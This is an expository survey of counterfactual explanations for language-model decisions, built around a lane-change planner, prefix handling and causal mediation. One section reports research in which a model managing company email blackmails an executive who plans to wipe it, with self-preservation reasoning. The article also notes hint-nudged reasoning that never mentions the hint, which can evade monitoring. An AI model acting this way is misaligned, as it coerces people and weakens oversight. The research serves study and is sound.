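# Counterfactual explanations for the decisions of autoregressive language models

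## Counterfactual explanations and how a language model reaches a decision

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would have led a model to a different decision. For example, if a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year but would have granted it had she earned £45,000, the higher salary is the explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to argue that a counterfactual can usefully explain an automated decision without describing the model's internals, which may involve millions of interacting variables. The explanation can help the applicant understand the refusal, contest it, or get a different result next time.

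A counterfactual explanation covers one decision on one input, and it is a claim about the model rather than about the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. "If he were not a Capricorn, she would not trust him" can be an accurate account of her belief even if the belief is silly. An explanation can likewise be accurate when a model relies on an irrelevant feature, and auditors are often looking for that kind of dependence.

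Researchers developed most of the theory of counterfactual explanations for classifiers, which map an input directly to a label. A language model usually writes text before making a decision, and the decision then depends on that text as well as on the input. Most of the difficulty in explaining the decision comes from this dependence on the model's own text.

### The classifier case

The earliest version of the idea was about text. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2014) explained why a classifier had flagged a web page as objectionable, so that advertisers could keep their ads off it, by finding a minimal set of words whose removal from the page would change the label. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, credit this as the original counterfactual method and note that it treats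 a document as an unordered bag of words. The method only deletes words, and Wachter and colleagues remarked that its heuristic does not extend easily to adding them or to continuous quantities such as income.

Their own definition is more general. Write f for the classifier, x for the original input and y′ for the label (or score) one would like to see instead. The counterfactual is the closest x′ for which f(x′) = y′. To find it, they solve

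arg min over x′, max over λ, of: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here d measures the distance between the original and the edited input, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises missing the target y′. In practice one solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until f(x′) is close enough to y′. The procedure resembles training a neural network, except that it adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed. Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points, partly to avoid poor local solutions and partly because the different endpoints can serve as alternative explanations.

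Three terms describe the quality of an edited input. *Validity* is the condition it must meet to count as changing the decision. For a classifier, this condition is f(x′) = y′, which can be checked by running the model once. *Proximity* is how close the edited input is to the original. *Plausibility* is how much it resembles an input the model could really receive.

These can conflict even in a small problem. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their entrance exam score and their race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1. They then asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and race 0. With plain squared distance, the search returned a grade-point average of 3.5, an exam score of 47.9 and a race of 0.9,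 a meaningless value. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned a grade-point average of −1.6. Only after they also rescaled each feature by how much it varies across students did the search return realistic values: 3.5, 33.1 and race 0. All three answers aimed at the same prediction, so validity does not distinguish them; they differ because the distance function and the limits on allowed values changed.

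For general use they suggest a different distance, the sum of the absolute changes with each one divided by that feature's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k across the data. Minimizing this distance tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps explanations short. Text has no equally natural distance, so researchers have had to choose their own.

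Plausibility also matters because searching for a counterfactual is nearly the same computation as searching for an adversarial perturbation, a barely visible change to a photograph that makes an image classifier mislabel it. Wachter and colleagues think such changes work because the altered image falls slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that it is at least as important for an edited input to come from a possible world as to be close to the original. An edit that flips the label by turning the input into gibberish shows only how the model responds to gibberish.

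They also warn that an edited input that changes a student's race shows that the prediction depends on race for that student, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect. In their results, the counterfactuals for black students changed race and those for white students did not, but race may still have played a part in the white students' scores. A counterfactual explanation shows one dependence among possibly many, which is also why they often prefer to give several.

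Around 2020, researchers developed similar methods for text classifiers, using neural networks to edit the text. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, define an edit e as valid when f(e(x)) equals the contrast label. MiCE uses the classifier's gradients to find influential words, blanks them out, and gives a second language model the contrast label as a hint for filling the gaps. It then checks the classifier's label, adjusts how much of the text to blank (up to 55%), and stops at the first edit that flips the label. In one example, a reading-comprehension model answers that Ann will travel "by train"; after an edit says that her hosts will meet her at her home on foot, instead of at the train station, the answer becomes "on foot". MiCE flipped the label of every film review tested and the answer to 91.5% of the reading-comprehension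 items, but it had to change about 17% of the words in the reviews and 33% in the comprehension passages, so "minimal" is a somewhat loose description. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, removed the classifier from the editing step. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences to rewrite a sentence on request, for instance by negating it or deleting a phrase, at places the user could mark. Polyjuice does not look for influential words or require a new label. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that Polyjuice's rewrites explain a particular model only when someone filters them by how much they change that model's prediction.

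Both approaches test an edit by classifying the edited text, which takes little compute and gives a definite result. MiCE also ranks its candidate edits by the probability of the contrast label, which a classifier returns in a single pass. A language model that reasons before it answers must generate its reasoning before this probability can be computed.

### How a language model produces text

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given an input x and the tokens generated so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The decoding procedure picks one token and appends it, and the model then computes new probabilities for the following position. Such models are called autoregressive because each output becomes part of the input to the next step.

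The probability of a whole output y₁, …, yₙ follows from the product rule:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the input and all the tokens before it. The product shrinks quickly as the sequence gets longer. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a sequence with a probability of about 0.006, so a long text can have a low probability even when each of its tokens was likely. People usually work with the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum.

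Suppose now that one token in the output states the model's choice. Call it the decision token, and call the text the model has generated before it the prefix. (The prefix does not include the input.) The two together form the generation trajectory, and the product rule splits its probability into two factors:

P(prefix, decision | x) = P(prefix | x) · P(decision | prefix, x)

The left-hand factor is the probability that the model writes that particular text, and the right-hand factor is the probability that it makes that choice after writing the text. An edit to x can change either factor or both.

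The output depends on both the distribution and the method used to pick a token from it. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so in principle it always gives the same output for the same input. That output may not be the most probable one overall. For example, if token A has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, while token B has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9, greedy decoding picks A and produces a sequence with probability 0.30, although the best sequence starting with B has probability 0.36.

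Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities. If, after some prefix, the model gives 0.7 to staying in lane, 0.2 to moving left and 0.1 to moving right, greedy decoding stays in lane every time, while sampling leaves the lane in about three runs out of ten. Many systems sample from a trimmed distribution. The editor in MiCE keeps the 30 most likely tokens, then samples from the smallest group of them that holds 95% of the probability. With any kind of sampling, two runs on the same input can differ. Goethals and colleagues note that rerunning a system on an unedited input might therefore produce the change one was trying to explain.

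### A planner that writes before it decides

LC-LLM, a model that predicts whether a nearby vehicle on a highway is about to change lanes, is a convenient running example because its outputs are short and follow a rigid template. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024, *LC-LLM*) built it by fine-tuning Llama-2-13b-chat, an openly available language model, on text descriptions of scenes from highD, a set of recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German highways. Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026, *DRIV-EX*) later trained three smaller language models on the same texts and treated them as planners, taking the predicted manoeuvre as the one the car itself would carry out. Their method, DRIV-EX, finds counterfactual explanations of such planners.

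The input begins with fixed instructions and then describes one scene. It gives the number of lanes, the vehicle's lane, speed and type, and its positions over the last two seconds. It then lists the nearest vehicle in each of up to eight directions, with its type, speed and distance.

The output opens with a heading, "Thought", under which the model lists notable features of the scene and then one potential behaviour. Next comes the intention, which starts with a digit: 0 to keep the lane, 1 to change left, 2 to change right. The output ends with a planned path of four points, one for each of the next four seconds. Two examples, both taken from the published material, show how this varies:

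| | Example in Peng and colleagues | Example in Cardiel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scene (in part) | A truck 21 m ahead at 86.90 km/h; a car to the front left at 125.03 km/h | Vehicle in the left lane, drifting right at 3.49 km/h; a car 80 m to the front right at 110.41 km/h |
| Notable features | Vehicle ahead is slower, so the way is blocked; it is a truck; front left is free; vehicle to the front right is slower | Sideways velocity of −3.49; front right is free |
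| Potential behaviour | Change to the left lane for overtaking | Irregular right lane change |
| Digit | 1 | 2 |
| End of the path | 103.26 m forward, 2.69 m to the left | 117.99 m forward, 2.35 m to the right |

Peng and colleagues used rules to generate the "Thought" lines in the training data. Sideways movement counts as notable above 1.5 km/h, and forward acceleration above 0.4 m/s². A direction (ahead, front left or front right) is "free" if the vehicle there is faster than the target vehicle and "blocked" if it is slower. A truck ahead counts if it is within 100 metres. Most of the prefix therefore summarizes the input.

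The potential-behaviour line in the "Thought" text states the manoeuvre one line before the digit does. The features can also reveal it, since the labelling rules mark the vehicle's being a truck as notable specifically in scenes where it went on to change right. Training on such data encourages a model to base the digit on the text above it, but the published scores do not establish how far it does so. Peng and colleagues checked 100 outputs by hand and gave the "Thought" text 97.2 points out of 100 for agreement with the labels. This is evidence that the text is usually correct, but it is little evidence that the digit depends on the text.

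Training does not treat the digit as special either. The training loss is the product rule in logarithmic form with a minus sign, summed over the tokens of the correct answer:

loss = −Σᵢ log P(correct token i | earlier tokens of the answer, scene)

The notable features, the digit and the coordinates all enter the same sum. LC-LLM has no separate component that decides.

### The decision token

A classifier's decision is always in a known place, but in generated text its position can vary. In the examples above, the digit follows five lines of "Thought" in one output and three in the other, so it might be the 90th token in one and the 50th in the other. The position can also change between sampled runs on the same scene if the model lists one more feature. Cardiel and colleagues therefore define the decision token by its role, as the token emitted at step T. Here T is a semantic position,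 that of the first token that encodes the driving decision, and its index may vary with the prefix.

With that in place they can write down what they are looking for. Let x° be the original scene description and y\* the target digit. They seek the edited input x that minimises a cost c(x°, x), subject to

y\* = arg max over z of P(z | y₁, …, y_T₋₁, x)

The target digit has to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary at the decision step, not just the most probable of the three digits. The cost c covers proximity and fluency, their proxy for plausibility. The condition matches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and is less informative about a system that samples. In the earlier illustration with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, an edit that changed them to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 would count as a flip to the left, though with sampling the car would still stay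 in its lane in nearly half of the runs.

The car follows the planned path, not the digit, so if the model output the digit for a right lane change and then planned a path straight ahead, flipping the digit would explain nothing of interest. Cardiel and colleagues tested whether the two agree by measuring how far each generated path drifts sideways. In the recorded data, a vehicle labelled as changing lanes always ends up more than 0.905 metres to one side, and a vehicle labelled as keeping its lane never does. On the edited inputs that DRIV-EX produced, digit and path agreed in 100% of cases for the planner based on Llama 3, 91.8% for the one based on Mistral and 90.0% for the one based on Qwen2.5. On unedited scenes, all three planners were above 99%. The digit is thus a good proxy for the plan, though for two of the planners it is less reliable on edited inputs, which is where one wants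 to use it. The template helps by putting the digit before the path. Many decisions, such as whether a reply is toxic, have no such token and need a different treatment.

Compare the two validity conditions:

- for a classifier, f(x′) = y′;
- for a language model, y\* = arg max over z of P(z | prefix, x′).

If a model answers with only the decision token, the prefix is empty and the definition by Wachter and colleagues applies unchanged. Otherwise the decision token depends on both the input and the prefix, so an edited input alone does not determine what to evaluate. For example, a proposed explanation might say that the vehicle drifting right at 3.49 km/h would have kept its lane had it been drifting at only 0.40 km/h, which is below the 1.5 km/h at which the labelling rules call sideways movement notable. The original prefix still lists a sideways velocity of −3.49 and an irregular right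 lane change. If that prefix is kept, the model has to choose a digit with the new velocity in the scene description and the old one in the prefix. If the model writes a new prefix for the edited scene, both lines may disappear, and the digit may change for that reason. Testing whether the edit flips the decision therefore requires specifying whether to evaluate the digit with the original prefix, with a new one, or as an average over all the prefixes the model might write.

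## The text written before the decision: keep it, regenerate it or average over it

An edit can affect the decision token both directly and through the prefix, the text the model writes before that token. Keeping the original prefix, having the model write a new one and averaging over all possible prefixes can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same edit.

Here p is a prefix, d is the target decision, and x and x′ are again the original and edited inputs. In the *fixed-prefix test*, we keep the original prefix after the edited input and compute P(d | p, x′). This takes a single pass because the model has nothing to generate. The result shows whether the model would have decided differently on the edited input after writing the original prefix.

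In the *regenerated-prefix test*, one gives the model only x′, lets it write its own prefix, and observes which decision follows. This shows what the model would have output if it had originally received x′. If the model samples, a single run shows only one of its possible outputs.

The *decision probability* takes the luck of a single run out by averaging over prefixes:

P(d | x′) = Σₚ P(p | x′) · P(d | p, x′)

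The sum weights each prefix by how likely the model is to write it for the edited input. Computing it exactly is infeasible for all but the shortest prefixes, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion prefixes of two tokens. In practice, one estimates it by running the model on x′ many times and taking the fraction of runs in which it decides d. If the token probabilities are available, averaging P(d | p, x′) over the sampled prefixes gives a steadier estimate from the same runs.

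Suppose a clerk reads a loan application and writes a memo, and a manager reads both and decides. To test whether a higher salary would have changed the decision, we could raise the salary on the application and leave the old memo attached, with its remark about the applicant's low income. The manager's new decision would show how much weight she gives to the application itself, but not what would have happened if the applicant had earned more, because the clerk would then have written a different memo.

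An applicant, or an engineer investigating a planner, usually wants to know what the model would decide if it started afresh from x′. For them, an edit is valid if that decision would be different. Keeping the original memo answers a narrower question, because the memo is itself a consequence of the input. The argument for keeping it is that the decision followed that particular text, and a counterfactual is supposed to hold everything else constant.

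### An example with two possible thoughts

The numbers in this example are fictional. A planner writes one of two thoughts, "keep" (k) or "overtake" (o), and then either changes lane or stays. On the original input it writes k with probability 0.90. After k it changes lane with probability 0.05, and after o with probability 0.95. Its overall probability of changing lane is

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14

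With greedy decoding, the planner writes k and stays in its lane. An auditor tries three edits, looking for one that would make it change lanes.

| Input | P(k) | P(change after k) | P(change after o) | Fixed-prefix test, keeping k | Regenerated-prefix test, greedy | Decision probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | – | – | 0.14 |
| Edit A | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.05 | flip | no flip | 0.061 |
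| Edit B | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.95 | no flip | flip | 0.815 |
| Edit C | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.95 | flip | flip | 0.73 |

Edit A passes the fixed-prefix test because the planner, once it has written k, now changes lane with probability 0.60. But on the edited input it writes k in only one run out of fifty. In the other forty-nine it writes o and then almost always stays in its lane. An auditor who offered Edit A as the explanation would be citing an edit that lowers the overall probability of a lane change from 0.14 to 0.061.

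Edit B makes the planner write o in 85% of runs, and a lane change usually follows. It doesn't change either conditional probability, so the decision stays the same when k is kept in place. The fixed-prefix test therefore rejects the most effective edit of the three. Edit C flips the decision under every test, because the planner still tends to write k but now usually changes lane after writing it.

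In the table, regenerating the prefix greedily gives the same verdicts as the decision probability, but the two can differ. Suppose that after an edit the model writes k with probability 0.60 and o with probability 0.40, and that it changes lane in 40% of cases after k and 95% after o. Greedy decoding would write k and stay in lane. A planner that samples would change lane with probability 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.62. Each verdict is correct for a system that decodes that way, so the test should use the deployed system's decoding method.

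### Direct effects and effects through the prefix

Edits B and C both work, but by different routes, which statisticians distinguish as direct and indirect effects. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a survey of problems in causal inference, describes a study of how a younger brother affects a first child's education. The brother may take up resources that the first child would otherwise have had, which is a direct effect. His birth may also lead parents who wanted a boy to have fewer children afterwards, which is an indirect effect through family size. For a language model, the edit corresponds to the brother and the prefix to family size.

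To separate the two effects, one has to combine an input with a prefix that belongs to another input. Let Q(a, b) be the probability of decision d when the prefix comes from runs on input b but the decision step reads input a:

Q(a, b) = Σₚ P(p | b) · P(d | p, a)

When a and b are the same input, this is the ordinary decision probability. The effects are then

- total effect: Q(x′, x′) − Q(x, x)
- direct effect: Q(x′, x) − Q(x, x)
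- effect through the prefix: Q(x′, x′) − Q(x′, x)

For Edit A, Q(x′, x) is 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.545. The direct effect is 0.545 − 0.14 = +0.405, and the effect through the prefix is 0.061 − 0.545 = −0.484. The edit directly raises the probability of a lane change but lowers it by more through the prefix.

The fixed-prefix test measures one term of the direct effect. With k in place, Edit A raises the probability of a lane change by 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. With o in place, it lowers it by 0.90. Weighting these changes by how often the planner writes each thought on the original input gives 0.90 × 0.55 − 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.405 again. A single fixed-prefix result can therefore be far from the average, and even averaging over all the original prefixes would leave out the edit's effect through the prefix.

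*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) uses the same construction for AI agents that take a series of actions. It changes one action, keeps every later action as it was in the actual run, and treats the change in outcome as the direct effect. The rest of the total effect is the mediated effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) defines a related version, called interventional effects, through randomised outcomes. This version suits sampled text because one can draw a prefix at random from the runs on one input and place it after another input.

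The definitions above change the input first and the prefix second, and one can equally go the other way. *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (2026), a paper on tailoring treatments to individuals, measures the indirect effect with the treatment still at its old value, and then the direct effect with the mediator already at its new one. Both orders add up to the same total, but the parts can differ:

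| Edit | Total effect | Direct, input changed first | Through prefix, input changed first | Direct, prefix changed first | Through prefix, prefix changed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.079 | +0.405 | −0.484 | −0.871 | +0.792 |
| B | +0.675 | 0 | +0.675 | 0 | +0.675 |
| C | +0.590 | +0.585 | +0.005 | +0.572 | +0.018 |

The order hardly matters for B and C, because B acts entirely through the prefix and C acts almost entirely without it. For A, both effects change sign when the order is reversed. Edit A makes lane changes more common after k and much rarer after o, so its direct effect is positive when most of the prefixes are k and negative when most are o. Anyone who reports a direct effect should say which prefixes they measured it on, or compute it in both orders and check whether the results agree.

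If one computes the effect through the prefix by subtracting the direct effect from the total, the two parts will always add up to the total, even if the code is wrong, so their sum can't be used to check the code. An earlier version of *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* reported that the sum and the total agreed to within 5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷. The later version drops the figure and explains that it measured only rounding error from the subtraction. A useful check is to run the code on a case whose effects one has worked out by hand, such as edits A, B and C.

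In studies of people, researchers can never observe someone who received a treatment but whose mediator stayed as it would have been without the treatment, so they need strong assumptions to estimate Q(x′, x). With a language model whose text can be edited, researchers can take the prefix written for one input, paste it after a different input, and read off the probability of the decision token. But the model may never have written that prefix after that input, which makes it less clear what its response means.

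### A planner that announces the manoeuvre before the digit

Cardiel and colleagues publish a driving case that shows both prefixes in full. The vehicle is a truck in the right lane of a three-lane highway. Another truck is 27 m ahead at 87.44 km/h, and a car is alongside on the left, 4 m away. Their edit raises the vehicle's speed, lowers the car's, and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

| | Original input | Edited input |
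|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 91.37 km/h | 97.37 km/h |
| Speed of the car alongside | 98.21 km/h | 93.21 km/h |
| Notable features | Front side blocked; left side blocked | Front side blocked; left side blocked; "right lane" |
| Potential behaviour | Following and keep lane | Change to the left lane for overtaking |
| Digit | 0 (keep lane) | 1 (change left) |
| End of the path | 99.44 m forward, 0.30 m to the left | 104.40 m forward, 3.23 m to the left |

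The new path leads to a collision after three seconds. In the new "Thought" text the planner still lists the left side as blocked, and two lines later it proposes moving into the left lane. (The edited scene also contradicts itself a little. The unedited position history has the truck covering 50.23 m in two seconds, which is about 90 km/h and does not fit the new speed.)

This edit passes the regenerated-prefix test. It would probably fail the fixed-prefix test, because the old text ends with "Following and Keep lane" and a planner trained on texts in which the digit agrees with that line would tend to write 0. The case would then resemble Edit B. Two crossed runs would settle this, one with the old "Thought" text after the new scene and one with the new text after the old scene. Cardiel and colleagues' validity condition fits either test, since the text before step T in their formula could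 be the old prefix or a new one.

If the direct effect were zero here, that would show only that the digit repeats the line above it. It is more informative to cut the prefix earlier, keeping only the feature lines and letting the planner write the potential behaviour for the new scene. If the manoeuvre changes while the features stay the same, the edit has influenced the choice without going through the features that are supposed to justify it.

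One published example comes close to this experiment by accident. Cardiel and colleagues had fine-tuned a planner on data with a deliberate link between trucks and right lane changes. The edit turns a car into a truck and shortens it from 5.05 m to 4.05 m. The planner writes the same three feature lines for both scenes: a forward acceleration of 1.26, a free front and a blocked right side. Then it writes "Normal Keep lane" for the car and "Change right to the slow lane" for the truck. The edit cannot have changed the decision through the listed features, because they stayed the same. A reader could not tell from either "Thought" text alone that the vehicle type mattered.

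### How early the text settles the decision

Free text, unlike the driving planner's template, doesn't mark where the choice is made, so one has to look for the point by resampling. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. At each token position in the model's answer to a question, they tried every alternative token that the model had given at least a 5% chance, up to ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They used a second language model to extract the final answers, which they weighted by their probabilities.

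This amounts to summing over prefixes at every point in the text instead of only at the start. It gives the decision probability at the first token and, near the last token, a value close to the one obtained by fixing the whole prefix. In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most probable until the 34th token. At that token the model named Mia Sara as the answer to a preliminary question, and from then on it was almost certain to give her name as the final answer. Its confidence was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last.

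Some turning points were at words or punctuation that carry little meaning. In a calculation about electricity use, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add a detail the question did not need. Bigelow and colleagues found no abrupt shifts in the outcome for questions about coin flips, but they found at least one in 43% of the questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and in 63% of those that required joining the last letters of several names. They analysed only 30 questions per task because each answer took about a million tokens, or roughly two dollars. The percentages describe one old model, but the method and the warning about late positions apply to other models too. Once the text has settled the answer, P(d | p, x′) may stay near 0 for almost any edit to the input, and a fixed-prefix test will then reject edits that would work.

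### Crossing inputs and reasoning

Several experiments since then have placed reasoning from one input after a different input, as the definition of Q requires. The clearest numbers come from *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), which tests a model that receives images and an instruction, writes a chain of reasoning and then controls a robot. With correct instructions, the robot succeeded in about 97% of attempts. When the researchers corrupted the instruction and let the model write its reasoning from it, success fell to 11.5%. When they kept the corrupted instruction but replaced the model's reasoning with the reasoning that fits the correct instruction, success rose to 59.3%.

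The corruption had a total effect of −85.8 percentage points, of which −38.0 was direct and −47.8 went through the reasoning. The researchers had registered a prediction that correct reasoning would leave a gap of only 5 to 15 points, so they had expected the reasoning to account for nearly all of the effect, but it accounted for a little over half. If this held for other systems, neither the fixed prefix nor the reasoning alone would be enough to predict what an edit does. The division assumes that the model processes the supplied reasoning as it would its own.

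In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did the reverse and placed reasoning from a changed input after the original input. They gave a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points over 100 runs. For each question, they picked one chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. For each sentence in the chain, they placed the reasoning up to and including that sentence after the question *without* the hint, and ran the model 100 times from there.

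The longer the transplanted part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues describe this as nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly alters many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the effects add up. The word "Wait", which such models tend to write when they reconsider, appeared 30% less often with the hint present. Removing the hint could therefore flip the answer mostly by changing the prefix, even though no sentence in the prefix refers to the hint.

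They selected only chains that had already arrived at the hinted answer, so their curves do not estimate the average effect through the prefix. Estimating that average requires drawing chains at random from all those written with the hint present, including the many that do not reach the hinted answer.

A study of job applications in the same work is closer to a typical counterfactual explanation, because the edit only changes a name. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, presenting the same résumé under names stereotypical of Black or White women or men. They used eight prompts on which the answer varied between runs and generated 500 chains of reasoning for each résumé and name. They then grouped similar sentences and regressed the decision on the name and on which groups appeared. In the comparison between Black women and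 White men, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on average, and the mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

Most of the bias appears to have gone through the text, as with Edit B, in which case a fixed-prefix test would have missed most of it. But the figure needs care because it comes from a regression on recorded chains, not from crossed runs. Macar and colleagues point out that a sentence like "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a refusal 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own, since the earlier text has already determined it. If the mediators include such sentences, a high mediated share partly reflects that the model tends to state its verdict just before giving it. The potential-behaviour line in the driving planner has the same problem.

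### Whether inserted text works like the model's own

All the crossed runs depend on the model responding to pasted text as it would to text it had just written. Macar and colleagues tested this directly. They call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it after the preceding text, and off-policy otherwise. In their main scenario, an AI system that manages a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe the system and is having an affair. Models in this position sometimes blackmail the executive. A second scenario concerns whistleblowing.

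They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from other models' reasoning or the same model's reasoning in other runs. For the on-policy version, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences changed the rates of both behaviours very little, while the on-policy ones had much larger effects and in some cases removed the behaviour entirely.

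In the blackmail scenario, 64.7% of the handwritten sentences shifted the model's plan in the text immediately after the insertion, against 67.4% of the on-policy ones, while 24.5% and 11.4% respectively had no effect on that text. The handwritten sentences changed the nearby text almost as often as the on-policy ones but changed the final decision far less, which suggests that the model often returned to its earlier plan. The on-policy sentences may also have had more effect partly because of their content, since a sentence that the model writes for the exact situation can name a specific alternative, while a handwritten one expresses doubt in general terms.

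The sentences taken from the same model in other runs are the most relevant to testing an edited input. The model wrote them itself, in another context, and they still had little effect. An old prefix kept after the input is edited is also the model's own text from another context. When the prefix quotes a speed that the edit has changed, the model may go along with the old text, ignore it or correct it. This matters little for Edit C, because the planner would still write k in 88% of runs. With Edit A it would write k in only 2%, so the fixed-prefix result describes how the planner behaves after a text it would hardly ever write for that input. Whether validity should formally require a likely text is a further question.

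Inserted text can also have a strong effect. In *Answer Engineering*, Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026) wrote rules that edit a model's reasoning during generation when it breaks a medical protocol. They tested the model on template-generated cases in which it had to tell sudden sensorineural hearing loss from a contrasting diagnosis. In cases of sudden hearing loss, the model complied with the protocol 25.1% of the time with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 83.5% of the time with the rules. On the contrasting condition, compliance rose from 58.9% to 77.9%.

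This does not necessarily conflict with the blackmail result. Macar and colleagues inserted one sentence and let the model continue freely, so it could recover. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia's rules can intervene again at the next violation, can force particular words, and target the distinctions on which the diagnosis depends. Fixing the whole prefix up to the decision token is more like applying these rules than inserting one sentence, because the model has no free text left in which to correct anything. The small effects of single inserted sentences are therefore weak evidence that a complete old prefix will have a small effect.

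An unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored an insertion either. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) compares the length of the reasoning before and after alterations, not counting the inserted text. Inserting random text or characters often made the rest of the reasoning more than 50% longer, even when the model recovered and answered correctly. Paraphrasing the reasoning shortened it by about 60% for most models and made the answers less robust. The paper links the shortening to the loss of expressions of doubt.

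After a sentence is removed, the model may write the same thing again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the content no longer reappeared. In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and affected the decision much more. If an auditor deletes a sentence from the prefix and the decision stays the same, they should check whether the content came back before concluding that the sentence was irrelevant.

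### When the provider hides the reasoning

Most of these experiments require access that users of commercial models may not have. An experimenter can keep a prefix only if they can read it and have the model continue from it. Bigelow and colleagues also needed the probabilities of alternative tokens, which commercial interfaces provided at the time. Macar and colleagues used openly available models. If a provider hides the reasoning, an outsider cannot run a fixed-prefix test or compute Q(x′, x), and so cannot separate the direct effect from the effect through the prefix.

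An outsider who can't see the prefix can still use the regenerated-prefix test and estimate the decision probability, because the model writes a new hidden prefix every time it runs on x′. The outsider sends the original and the edited input repeatedly and compares how often each decision occurs. For the planner in the example, the rate of lane changes would go from 14% to about 6% with Edit A, 82% with Edit B and 73% with Edit C. That is enough to reject A and accept the other two. These rates are also what a person affected by the decision mainly wants to know.

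The outsider cannot see that B and C work by different routes. The difference matters for catching bad decisions by monitoring the reasoning. If an edit works only through the text, as with B, the reasoning changes along with the decision, though perhaps as subtly as it did with the professor's hint. But an edit that works almost entirely outside the text, as with C, may change the decision while leaving the reasoning much the same.

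Outsiders can try to work around hidden reasoning, but doing so changes what they are testing. Some interfaces show a summary of the reasoning, but pasting it into the prompt gives the model a text that differs from what it wrote. Outsiders can also ask the model to reason in its visible reply and then edit that prefix, but hidden reasoning may still come before it, and a model that reasons visibly may decide differently from the deployed one. The provider could run the crossed tests itself and publish Q(x, x), Q(x′, x), Q(x, x′) and Q(x′, x′) for a given edit. Outsiders could then compute both decompositions without seeing any of the reasoning, although they could check only Q(x, x) and Q(x′, x′), where the input and the prefix belong together.

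## Whether a valid flip also needs a likely generation

With Edit A, the planner prefers a lane change only after a thought that it would hardly ever write for the edited input. One way to exclude such edits is to count an edit as valid only if the decision flips and the text leading up to it is likely. Cardiel and colleagues proposed this in February 2026, in the first version of their DRIV-EX paper, where they wrote in their review of earlier work that a valid counterfactual must also preserve the high likelihood of the preceding generation.

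The second version, from April 2026, omits the sentence. Cardiel and colleagues now say only that counterfactual methods for text classifiers do not carry over to their setting because they were designed for classifiers. Removing a sentence from a literature review is weak evidence that they changed their minds, but the claim was never part of their method. In both versions, the formal definition requires the target digit to rank first at the decision step and sets no condition on the probability of the text before it.

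They do report a likelihood score, called minimum fluency, which a reader could mistake for the missing condition. It is the lowest probability of any editable token in the scene description:

min fluency(x) = min over editable tokens j of P_F(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)

F is a separate version of the language model, fine-tuned to predict scene descriptions. The score therefore measures how natural the edited input is and does not involve the planner's output. Assessing the "Thought" text would require the planner's own probabilities. Those probabilities would be a poor measure of how natural the scene description is, because the planner follows the training recipe of Peng and colleagues, which leaves the input tokens out of the training loss.

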